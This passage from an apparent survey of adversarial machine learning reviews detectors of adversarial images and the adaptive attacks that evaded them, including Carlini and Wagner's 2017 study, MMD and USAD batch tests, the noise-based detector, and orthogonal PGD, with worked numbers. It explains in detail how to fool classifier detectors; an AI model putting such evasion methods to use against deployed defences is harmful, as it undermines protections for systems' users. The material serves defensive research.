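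The third sign appears clearly in Ma and colleagues' adaptive test and in Cohen and colleagues' adaptive test of NNIF on SVHN. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although a defence can hide its gradients without showing them.

The sigmoid that Sitawarin and Wagner used for the vote can also smooth NNIF's ranks, which Cohen and colleagues considered hard to attack. If $d_i$ is the distance from the input to training example $i$, the rank of that example is one plus the number of examples that are closer, which is approximately

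$$1+\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(d_i-d_j).$$

In the toy example with three cats and three dogs, dog D has rank 3 among the neighbours of the altered cat. With a steepness of 4, the smooth version of the rank is 2.93, and unlike the true rank, it changes a little whenever the input changes. An attacker could use it to move chosen dogs up the list of neighbours. The influence scores would remain an obstacle, because those dogs must also be among the most helpful examples once the image has changed.

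## Ten early detectors and the attacks that evaded them

The neighbour-based detectors in the previous section date from 2018. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had collected ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject and evaded all of them.

Carlini and Wagner used the $L_2$ form of their own attack and chose in advance which wrong label the classifier should give. Their MNIST classifier labelled 99.4% of clean images correctly, and their CIFAR-10 classifier 91.5%. They rebuilt seven of the ten detectors because the code was not public and asking the inventors for it did not help.

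Their attack has no fixed budget, so they judged each detector by how much it raised the average $L_2$ size of a successful change, compared with the same attack on an unprotected network. The table shows the first stage of testing, in which the attacker has zero knowledge of the detector.

| Group | What the detector does | Result against the zero-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifiers | Adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier | MNIST: 98.5% detected; CIFAR-10: 70%, with 40% false positives |
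| | Trains a separate network on images | MNIST: 98% detected; CIFAR-10: as above |
| | Trains a separate network on the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% detected, with 28% false positives |
| Principal components | Looks for weight on an image's minor components | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 |
| | Lets the classifier see only the major components | No separate test |
| | Analyses components of the inner layers | First stage on MNIST: 62% detected, with 37% false positives |
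| Distribution tests | Compares a batch of inputs with natural images | Fails on both |
| | Estimates how densely training images surround the input | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 |
| Randomisation and blurring | Switches off random parts of the network | MNIST: 75% detected; CIFAR-10: 95% |
| | Blurs the image before classifying it | MNIST: 80% no longer misclassified |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse at this stage than researchers had believed. The detector on the inner layers, for example, caught 99% of images from FGSM or JSMA, but both attacks are weaker than Carlini-Wagner.

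### Second classifiers and the joint loss

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed adding an extra class for adversarial inputs. They trained an ordinary network, made adversarial versions of its training data, labelled these "adversarial", and trained a new network on both sets. They tested this on MNIST, Android malware and medical data. On two of the datasets, the new network put over 80% of adversarial inputs in the extra class. On the third it caught few, but the attacker had to make changes 150% larger.

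Existing attack methods can evade this detector because the new network is an ordinary classifier with eleven classes, and the attacker only has to target one of the first ten. Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every MNIST image, and the average change to an image rose from 2.05 to 2.26. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that such attacks defeat their approach, but add that they need more computation.

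Gong and colleagues trained a separate network that only answers "natural" or "adversarial". The attacker now has two networks to fool. Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function by treating "detected" as an additional class. The function, $G$, leaves the classifier's logits $Z_F(x)_j$ as they are and adds a score for "detected". If the detector has a single logit $Z_D(x)$ that is positive when it rejects the image, this score is

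$$G_{\text{detected}}(x) = \big(1+Z_D(x)\big)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j.$$

Suppose the classifier gives an altered cat a score of 8 for "dog" and 6 for "cat", and the detector's logit is 0.5. The score for "detected" is (1 + 0.5) × 8 = 12, the highest of the three. If the attacker lowers the detector's logit to −0.25, the "detected" score falls to 6 and the answer becomes "dog". In general, as long as the classifier's top logit is positive, "detected" has the highest score exactly when the detector rejects the image. The attacker can run the usual Carlini-Wagner attack on $G$ with "dog" as the target, since "dog" must outscore both "cat" and "detected" to be the answer.

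Multiplying by the top logit is meant to keep the gradient of the loss fairly steady during the search, which is necessary because the best value of the constant $c$ is roughly one divided by that gradient.

That rules out using probabilities. When two classes have logits 12 apart, a small increase in the lower logit raises that class's probability by only about 0.000006 times the increase. At the boundary between the classes, the factor is 0.25, about 40,000 times larger. $G$ avoids this problem because it is mostly linear in the logits.

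With this function, Carlini and Wagner evaded Gong's detector on every MNIST image, with an average change of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, both detectors raised the average change by less than 5%. Metzen and colleagues' detector on the classifier's inner layers did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, raising the average change by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes remained invisible.

The attacker doesn't need the detector's parameters either. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained one network with the extra class on each half, and attacked the second network using only the first. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same success rate without the extra class. In a similar test on Metzen's detector, 84% of the images that fooled one copy also fooled another, and designing the images to be misclassified with higher confidence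 raised this to 98%.

### Principal components and the black border

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies and ranks them from most variation to least. The last of these directions, or components, account for almost none of the differences between images. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images have more weight on the last components than natural images do, and proposed using this to detect them.

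Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST. They averaged the absolute weight of each of the 784 components over natural images and over adversarial images. The averages did not differ for the first components but differed greatly for the last ones.

They then found that the detector was mostly checking whether the border of the image was black. MNIST digits sit in the centre of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last components consist mainly of those pixels, and the last 74 account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation in the training set. An ordinary attack alters pixels everywhere, including the border, where even a tiny amount of grey is far larger than the natural variation.

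Photographs have no such border, and on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner found no difference between natural and adversarial images. On MNIST, an attacker could probably avoid detection by leaving the border pixels alone. Carlini and Wagner used a more general method that allows changes only along the first $k$ components, so the adversarial image has exactly the same weight on the later components as the original.

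Bhagoji and colleagues took the idea further and trained the classifier on only the first $K$ components, so changes to the others have no effect. If adversarial examples depended on the last components, this should make them much harder to produce. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such networks, with $K$ between 9 and 784. The network with 25 components was nearly three times as hard to attack as the one with all 784.

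However, these were fully connected networks, which treat the image as a list of numbers and ignore which pixels are neighbours. Almost any standard convolutional network with no defence was harder to attack and more accurate than the best of them. Carlini and Wagner also tried reducing each image to its first components, turning the result back into an image and giving it to a convolutional network. That network was no more robust than the same network without the reduction.

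The remaining detector in this group, by Xin Li and Fuxin Li, applies the analysis to the classifier's inner layers. It chains simple classifiers, one per layer, and accepts an image only if all of them do. On an older attack, the first classifier in the chain had caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the same classifier wrongly rejected 37% of natural MNIST images. False positives accumulate along the chain, so five independent tests with that rate would reject 90% of natural images. The full chain rejected 92% of them on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

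### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues proposed two detectors, and these cost the attacker the most. The first measures how close an image lies to the training images of its predicted class. If the classifier assigns the label $t$ to an image $x$, $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label, and $h$ gives the embedding, the density is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\Big(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

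The detector rejects images whose density is below a threshold. The formula in Carlini and Wagner's paper is missing the minus sign, without which the density would grow with distance and the detector would reject the most typical images.

For example, let $\sigma=1$ and suppose the class has three training images. An input at distances 1, 1 and 2 from them has a density of 0.25. An input at distances 3, 3 and 4 has a density of 0.00008. Each distance increases by only 2, but the density falls by a factor of about 3,000.

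On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with the closest adversarial example they could find, and the adversarial image had the higher density in 80% of cases. A threshold on density would therefore tend to reject the original images before the adversarial ones.

On MNIST, the detector did catch the ordinary attack, so they added a term to the attack's objective:

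$$\ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x')-m,\;0\big),$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\log\mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. The logarithm turns the two densities in the example into 1.4 and 9.4, which are easier to balance against the other terms. The penalty reaches zero once the altered image is more typical of its new class than half of that class's training images are of theirs. It pulls the image towards the wrong class, whereas the version that Cohen and colleagues tried on NNIF pulled it back towards the original one.

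Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial image, which the detector usually caught, and then used it as the starting point for the new objective. This let them use different values of $c$ for fooling the classifier and evading the detector. To save time, they calculated the density from 100 random training images.

The attack worked, but the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice it. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it shared with the defender, did equally well.

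Carlini and Wagner suggest that the method works on MNIST because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and earlier researchers had found that similar classifiers resist attacks on MNIST. This fits the results for the neighbour-based detectors, since attacks on MNIST often had to alter the digit itself.

### Dropout uncertainty

Feinman's second detector runs the network many times with random units switched off, a technique called dropout that normally serves only in training. The hope is that a natural image keeps its label whichever units are off, while an adversarial image does not. If $F_r(x)$ is the list of class probabilities in run $r$, the uncertainty over $L$ runs is

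$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2-\Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|_2^2.$$

This is the variance of each class probability across the runs, summed over the classes. Two runs that both give (0.9, 0.1) have an uncertainty of 0. If the second run gives (0.3, 0.7) instead, the uncertainty is 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and rejected images with an uncertainty above 0.02.

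This detector caught 95% of zero-knowledge attacks on CIFAR-10, the highest rate of the ten. For the first adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner reused the function $G$, replacing the detector's logit with $U(x)$ minus the threshold, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images.

The detector would have looked fairly robust if the attackers had stopped there. They found that the attack had failed because of scale. $U$ depends on probabilities, not logits, so the attack could not find a good value of $c$ and the search rarely made progress.

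Their second attack ignores $U$ altogether. If every version of the network gives the same wrong answer with similar probabilities, the uncertainty is automatically low. They drew $K$ random sets of units to switch off, which gives $K$ fixed networks with logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, and added up the ordinary losses:

$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

Each term uses logits, so the scale problem disappears. An image that fools enough of these networks will probably also fool the ones the detector draws later. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

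On MNIST, the average change to an image rose from 2.05 to 3.68, more than for any other detector except kernel density. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner put at about five times the usual size, but the change was still invisible.

The attack is harder here because the attacker has to fool networks whose exact form is unknown, as when attacking a system without access to its parameters. Losing access to the detector's parameters therefore makes little further difference. On CIFAR-10, an adversarial image needs a change about four times as large if it must also fool another network. On MNIST, images made for one network fooled another 90% of the time, and making the changes 15% larger raised this to 98%. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation the most promising direction for future detectors.

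The blurring detector, also by Li and Li, replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it. This undid 80% of ordinary adversarial changes on MNIST, and an attacker who didn't know about the blur needed changes three times as large to be sure they would survive it. But the blur is equivalent to a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so an attacker who knows about it can treat it as the network's first layer and attack the combined network. The changes needed are then no larger, on average, than they would be without the blur.

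### The tally and the advice

Of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner count five that add no robustness, three that add a little, and two that help only on simple datasets. The dropout detector is hard to place in these groups, because on CIFAR-10 it increased the size of the change needed to evade detection more than any other detector did. Carlini and Wagner also describe it as the only one of the ten they did not completely break.

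Detectors that used a second network were the least effective. Carlini and Wagner find this unsurprising, because an attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two. Tests on raw pixels were too simple to withstand strong attacks. More generally, they knew of no property that separates all adversarial images from natural ones. Each difference the detectors' inventors had found was specific to particular attacks or, in the case of the black border, to a particular dataset.

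Most of their advice on testing follows from these cases. Researchers should start with a strong iterative attack, because most detectors that catch FGSM or JSMA fail against stronger attacks. They should then attack the detector themselves by minimising a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools the classifier and passes the detector. The dropout case shows that one failed attack is not enough to establish that a detector works, since the choice of function decided whether the attack succeeded.

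They also ask researchers to report results on more than MNIST. Detectors that their inventors had tested only on MNIST did badly on CIFAR-10. Some left the classifier inaccurate, some missed even FGSM images, and the rest were weaker against attack than the other detectors. Finally, they ask researchers to release their code.

### Testing a whole batch

Grosse and colleagues also proposed a detector that examines many inputs together. The defender has a set of natural images and a second set that is either all natural or all adversarial, and wants to know which. This is easier than judging each image separately, because small differences add up over a batch.

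They argued that such a test has to work in principle. Adversarial images of cats can't follow the same distribution as the cats in the training set, because if they did, the classifier would label them correctly. A consistent statistical test finds any difference between two distributions if the samples are large enough.

The argument guarantees a difference only among images of the same true class, but the defender doesn't know the true classes of new inputs. When all classes are mixed, the difference could be far smaller, and the argument puts no limit on how many images the test would need.

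The test they chose measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel $k$, a function that gives high values to similar inputs, and compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from one distribution and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. To decide whether a value is large, the test repeatedly shuffles all the inputs into two new sets and recalculates the value. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original, and the test reports a difference if the p-value is below a threshold such as 5%.

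For example, with the sets {0, 1} and {3, 4} and the kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2)$, the estimate of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.73. The other two ways of splitting the four numbers into pairs give about −0.38 and −0.35. (An estimate can be negative although the true value can't.) The original split has the highest value, but there are only three splits, so the p-value can't be lower than one third, and four inputs are too few to show a difference of any size at the 5% level.

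Grosse and colleagues reported that 50 adversarial inputs were often enough for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, and that it could work with between 10 and 100. They used weaker attacks such as FGSM and JSMA. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack, which they had not adapted to evade it. They found no difference between natural and adversarial images with 100 MNIST images or with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Because MMD is one of the most powerful tests of its kind, they concluded that statistical tests would need major changes before they could detect adversarial examples.

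### What a better kernel changed

In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) reran the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and confirmed the failure. They attribute it to three mistakes in how the earlier researchers had used MMD.

The first concerns the kernel, which compared images pixel by pixel. Two photographs of dogs may share few pixel values, so pixel comparison is a poor measure of whether they are alike. Gao and colleagues instead compare features from the classifier's later layers, where natural images form clear groups by class and adversarial ones do not.

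The second is that nobody had tuned the kernel. Its bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, strongly affects how many inputs the test needs. Gao and colleagues choose the kernel's parameters to maximise the estimated chance of detecting a difference.

The third is that shuffling is valid only if the inputs are independent. An attacker might make several adversarial images from one photograph, and these will resemble each other. Gao and colleagues found up to 14% more dependence within sets of adversarial images than within sets of natural ones. If the inputs are dependent, the ordinary test can report false differences more often than its stated 5%. Gao and colleagues replace shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the estimate by random weights that are correlated from one input to the next.

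With these changes, the test does detect adversarial images. This overturns the 2017 result but not the broader conclusion Carlini and Wagner drew from their ten cases, because that conclusion depends on whether the difference persists when an attacker tries to remove it.

### USAD and the batch it needs

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *USAD* that even the improved test, which they call SAMMD, needs large batches. Against PGD with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, it detects 83.2% of batches of 50 adversarial images but only 29.2% of batches of 10. They argue that MMD mainly detects a shift in the features' average, while adversarial images differ more in how their features vary. USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection) measures two kinds of variation.

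- Spread is one minus the average similarity between different images in a batch. USAD takes the squared difference between the spread of the new batch and that of a set of clean images.
- Response to noise describes how the features of a single image move when small random noise is added to the pixels. USAD adds noise 200 times, computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features, and uses MMD to compare these matrices between the two sets.

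It then combines the two numbers, accounting for how much they vary and correlate on clean data. It uses shuffling to set a threshold that at most 5% of clean batches should exceed.

In their main adaptive test, Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. The attack was a version of PGD that raises the classification loss while lowering the detector's statistic. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 batches detected at a budget of 4/255. In each adaptive row, the attack targets that row's statistic.

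| Detector and attack | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD, ordinary PGD | 29.2 | 48.6 | 65.0 | 83.2 |
| USAD, ordinary PGD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spread alone, adaptive | 18.6 | 32.6 | 41.6 | 61.4 |
| Response to noise alone, adaptive | 38.8 | 71.4 | 76.8 | 91.4 |
| USAD, adaptive | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

The attack behind these apparently strong results was weak. Zhou and colleagues set their iterative attacks to five steps, each a fifth of the budget, which leaves almost no room to correct a step in the wrong direction. The objective also subtracts one statistic for the whole set from the sum of the losses on all the images, with no weight to bring the two to a similar size. The same kind of mismatch spoiled the first attack on dropout.

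A second test, in the appendix, used an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack with 200 steps per image. USAD detected 44.8% of batches of 50 adversarial images, whereas in the main test it had detected every batch of that size. Zhou and colleagues stress the comparison with PFD, a recent detector that judges images one at a time and caught none of the images in the second test.

A stronger attack might do even better. This one used fixed weights for the three parts of its objective, with no search for better ones. Its average change was only 0.072 in $L_2$, less than half of what Carlini and Wagner needed on CIFAR-10 with no detector, though on a different network, so an attacker could probably make larger changes.

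Zhou and colleagues reply that larger batches restore the advantage, since any difference an attack leaves becomes detectable with enough images. But the attacker can send adversarial images more slowly, so that they arrive among other people's natural ones. The next table shows how often USAD flags such mixed batches, for ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255 and 100 clean images for comparison.

| Share of adversarial images | Batch of 50 (%) | Batch of 200 (%) | Batch of 1,000 (%) |
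|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0 | 88.9 | 96.1 |
| 5% | 15.0 | 31.9 | 39.6 |
| 2% | 5.0 | 9.4 | 11.1 |

When 2% of the images are adversarial, a batch of 50 contains one, and USAD flags such a batch no more often than its allowed false-alarm rate on clean batches. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample size for detection. This size is $nm/(n+m)$, where $n$ is the number of clean comparison images and $m$ is the batch size. With $n=100$, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, and no batch can raise it above 100. The defender would also have to enlarge the clean set, which makes each test slower.

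The test also responds to harmless changes in the data. Zhou and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs of the same ten classes. The spread test flagged 9.75% of these clean batches and the noise test 7.77%, both above the intended 5%. When the thresholds were raised so that only 1% were flagged, more than 99% of ordinary PGD batches were still detected, but the researchers did not repeat this with an adaptive attack.

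Zhou and colleagues propose USAD as a monitor that triggers closer inspection, not as a replacement for detectors that judge single images. Flagging a batch does not identify which inputs are adversarial, although the statistics can rank them by how much each contributed. At the 5% level, a service that receives 1,000,000 natural inputs would test 20,000 batches of 50 and raise up to about 1,000 false alarms.

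## Five later detectors and attacks that meet two conditions at once

After 2017, designers began to attack their own detectors. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020, but many of these tests were still too weak.

### A test that adds noise

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) added small random noise to an image and measured how a classifier's logits changed. A natural image should keep roughly the same logits, because training usually makes a network tolerant of noise. An adversarial change is tuned to the exact pixels of one image, so they expected noise to undo part of it and move the logits back towards the true class.

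On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, an adversarial image was about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset, which makes a drift towards the original's class plausible. The drift usually did not go far enough to restore the correct label, so a defender can't just classify a noisy copy of the image, and the detector uses the direction of the drift instead.

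Let $y$ be the label that the classifier gives to an image $x$, and let $i$ be any other class. The lead of $y$ over $i$ is the difference between their logits, and the detector measures how much of that lead disappears, on average, under random noise $\eta$:

$$g_i(x)=\big[Z(x)_y-Z(x)_i\big]-\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_y-Z(x+\eta)_i\big].$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues rescale $g_i$ for each pair, using its mean and standard deviation on natural training images. The detector rejects the image if the rescaled score exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. The class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most is also a guess at the true label. A logistic regression trained on these scores recovered the correct label for 92.7% of adversarial images, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 96.0%.

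On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD images and rejected 0.2% of natural ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it caught at least 99.6% with each of five networks, at false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%, but the budget was only 2/255. The detector did a little worse on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was not used to calibrate it. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it caught 91.6% of Carlini-Wagner images and rejected 4.8% of natural ones.

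Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They computed each PGD step from the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, following the method Carlini and Wagner had used to defeat the dropout detector. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, with 4.5% false positives. They also tried differentiating through the detector, but this worked less well. They write that even an attacker aware of the defence "cannot evade" it, although it accepted 28.6% of the attacked images.

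### Copying the logits of a natural image

Tramèr and colleagues found the weakness by looking at the two bracketed terms in the formula separately. The first is the classifier's confidence without noise, and the second is the confidence that remains when noise is added. An attacker has to make the difference between them small. The invented figures below illustrate how each kind of attack affects the two terms.

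| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Copy of a natural image's logits | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

A threshold of 2 accepts the first and last inputs and rejects the others. The Carlini-Wagner image lies just across the boundary, so noise easily moves it back. PGD makes the lead as large as it can, so noise can reduce it a lot even if the label never changes. Averaging over noise during the attack preserves more of the lead, but the resulting answer is still abnormally confident. Averaging had worked against the dropout detector because that detector didn't penalise overconfidence.

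A successful attack needs an image that is about as confident, and about as resistant to noise, as a natural one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the resulting images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise, and so needs more computation, caught 10%. It did worse because each of the ten tests must be more lenient to keep the overall false-positive rate the same. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged this new objective over noise, and the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate for natural images. Another group independently found a very similar attack and published it in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

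The same idea could work against NNIF if the attacker copied a natural image's embedding instead of its logits. The influence scores might not match exactly, because they also depend on the earlier layers.

Copying logits is much harder when the classifier has had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues expected their attack to fail against the noise test in that case, and they left open how well adversarial training and the noise test together would resist a better attack.

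### Four more signals

In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked four previously unbroken detectors from computer-security and machine-learning conferences. The attacker had perfect knowledge of each detector.

**Trapdoors.** Shan and colleagues plant patterns in the classifier during training to give attackers an easy shortcut. For CIFAR-10, they used five sets of randomly chosen 3 by 3 squares for each label. A gradient search for the label "dog" should then find the pattern planted for dogs before any other way to fool the network. The defender records the average activations that each pattern produces, called its signature, and rejects any input whose activations point in nearly the same direction. The comparison leaves out randomly selected neurons. FGSM, a simple attack, reduced the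 classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated its images from natural ones with an AUC of 99.4%.

**Dense-layer activations.** Sperl and colleagues run natural and adversarial images through the classifier, record the activations in its dense (fully connected) layers, and train a second network to tell the two groups apart. The method closely resembles Metzen's 2017 detector, which Carlini and Wagner evaded.

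**Sensitivity inconsistency.** Tian and colleagues assume that adversarial images lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary between classes, so a slight shift of the boundary would change their labels but not those of natural images. To shift the boundary, they train a second classifier with the same structure as the first plus an extra layer that applies a wavelet transform, which separates coarse shapes from fine detail. The detector compares the two classifiers' outputs for each class and rejects an image if they differ too much.

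Measurements by Roth and colleagues give some reason to doubt that adversarial images always lie near a boundary. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the average $L_2$ distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for PGD images and 0.27 for natural images. Distance differs from curvature, but an attacker can evidently place an image further from the boundary than a typical natural image.

**Pixel statistics.** Liu and colleagues detect adversarial changes with methods from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. One of their two sets of features, SPAM, uses the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row with the values 100, 101, 103 and 104, subtracting each pixel from the one before it gives −1, −2 and −1. SPAM records how often one difference follows another, for values from −3 to 3, which makes 49 combinations. It averages these over the four straight directions and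 separately over the four diagonals, giving 98 features. A budget of 0.01 lets an attacker change each pixel by about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. That is as large as many of the differences SPAM counts, so a careless attacker leaves a clear trace.

### Budget spent on a condition already met

An adaptive attack has two conditions to meet, a wrong label and acceptance by the detector. PGD can't enforce either by moving the image back after each step, as it does with the budget, because each depends on the output of a complicated function. The usual solution is to minimise a weighted sum,

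$$\ell(x')+\lambda\,g(x').$$

Here $\ell$ is the highest rival logit minus the target class's logit, so it is negative when the classifier predicts the target label. The detector's score $g$ is negative when the detector accepts the image. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much evading the detector matters relative to fooling the classifier.

Suppose the search can reach three images within the budget, and only B satisfies both conditions.

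| Image | $\ell$ | $g$ | Sum, $\lambda=0.5$ | Sum, $\lambda=1$ | Sum, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fools the classifier, but detected | −6 | 2 | −5 | −4 | −2 |
| B: succeeds | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| C: accepted, but labelled correctly | 2 | −4 | 0 | −2 | −6 |

When the weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 1, the sum is lowest for A, and when it is 2, the sum is lowest for C. No weight makes the sum lowest for B, because B's sum is below A's only when $\lambda$ is above 1.67, and below C's only when $\lambda$ is below 1. A tester who tried every weight would still fail, and might conclude that the detector was robust.

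Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. Part of image A's budget went to making the classifier far more confident than necessary, while the detector still rejects the image. They add that a single fixed weight might not work throughout the search, because even if some weight is right at the end, the search may need a different one at the beginning.

A partial remedy is to count any negative term as zero. In the example, B's sum is then 0, while A's and C's are positive for any weight. Carlini and Wagner used such a cut-off in their 2017 penalty for kernel density. However, the weight still matters while neither condition is met, and the search can still go wrong if one gradient is much larger than the other.

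### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues drop the weight and work on one condition at a time. Each step of their selective attack lowers the classifier's loss if the classifier does not yet give the target label, and otherwise lowers the detector's score. The two gradients are never added together, so it doesn't matter if one is larger. Because the choice depends only on the label, the attack keeps lowering the detector's score even after the image passes the detector, which helps if the defender uses a stricter threshold.

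In the selective attack, a step that lowers the classifier's loss can raise the detector's score, and vice versa. Suppose an image has only two pixels, the gradient of the classifier's loss is (3, 1), and the gradient of the detector's score is (−2, 1). To lower the classifier's loss, the attacker moves the image against the first gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the pixels change by (−0.3, −0.1). If the gradients stay the same, the loss falls by 1.0, but the detector's score rises by 0.5. If this step produces the target label, the attacker next moves the image against the detector's gradient, which changes the pixels by (0.2, −0.1). The detector's score falls by 0.5, back to where it began, and the classifier's loss rises by 0.5, which may be enough to lose the target label again.

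The orthogonal attack avoids this by removing from each step the part that affects the other condition. To lower the classifier's loss, the attacker takes the classifier's gradient and subtracts its component along the detector's gradient:

$$(3,1)-\frac{(3,1)\cdot(-2,1)}{\|(-2,1)\|_2^2}\,(-2,1)=(3,1)+(-2,1)=(1,2).$$

The result is perpendicular to (−2, 1), since $1\times(-2)+2\times1=0$. A step of 0.1 against it changes the pixels by (−0.1, −0.2), which lowers the classifier's loss by 0.5 and leaves the detector's score unchanged. This single step produces the same image as the two selective steps.

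Once the classifier gives the target label, the attacker instead takes the detector's gradient and removes its component along the classifier's gradient, which leaves (−0.5, 1.5). Moving against this vector with a step size of 0.1 lowers the detector's score by 0.25 without changing the classifier's loss.

These calculations hold only to first order, for steps small enough that the gradients hardly change. Moving the image back within the budget can also disturb the right angle, as can the sign operation in ordinary $L_\infty$ PGD. The sign operation would turn (1, 2) into (1, 1), and a step against (1, 1) raises the detector's score. Bryniarski and colleagues write their steps without the sign operation.

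The formula in the paper reverses the two arguments of the projection, so a reimplementation of the attack should follow this description in words instead. Taken literally, the formula would turn (3, 1) into (4.5, 1.5), a longer step in the same direction that does not protect the other condition.

The orthogonal step is also a weighted sum, but the method recalculates the weight at every step. Here the weight is 1, because (3, 1) plus (−2, 1) is (1, 2). If the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, the weight is negative and the method loses useful progress. With a detector gradient of (2, 1), a plain step of 0.1 against (3, 1) would lower the classifier's loss by 1.0 and the detector's score by 0.7. The orthogonal step would lower the classifier's loss by only 0.02 and leave the detector's score unchanged.

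### The four detectors tested again

For each attack, Bryniarski and colleagues chose a wrong label at random. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave that label and the detector accepted the image. The table gives success rates in percent for an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255. The first three columns of figures are for a threshold that rejects 5% of natural images, and the last is for one that rejects 50%. The steganalysis test used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10.

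| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal | Better of the two at 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2 | 99.8 | 100 | 93 |
| Dense layers | At most 13 | 83 | 37.4 | 44.1 |
| Sensitivity | At most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 76.6 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | Not run | 98.8 | 54 |

With a budget of 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded 100% of the time against all four detectors at a 5% false positive rate. Even with thresholds low enough to reject half of all natural images, which would make the classifier useless for most purposes, the detectors missed between 62% and 98% of orthogonal attacks at that budget.

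On a single graphics card, the attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet. For the first three detectors, Bryniarski and colleagues worked from the designers' code or trained models. The designers of the trapdoor and dense-layer detectors also confirmed that the adversarial images evaded their defences, so a faulty copy of either detector is unlikely to explain those results.

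The steganalysis result is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt Liu and colleagues' MATLAB detector in another language and changed parts of it. They kept the SPAM features but replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a three-layer network, because the ensemble was hard to differentiate and they did not consider it essential. They also left out the second, more complex set of features, which they expected to add little. The 98.8% is therefore good evidence that SPAM features don't reliably reveal adversarial changes, but Bryniarski and colleagues did not test the original detector.

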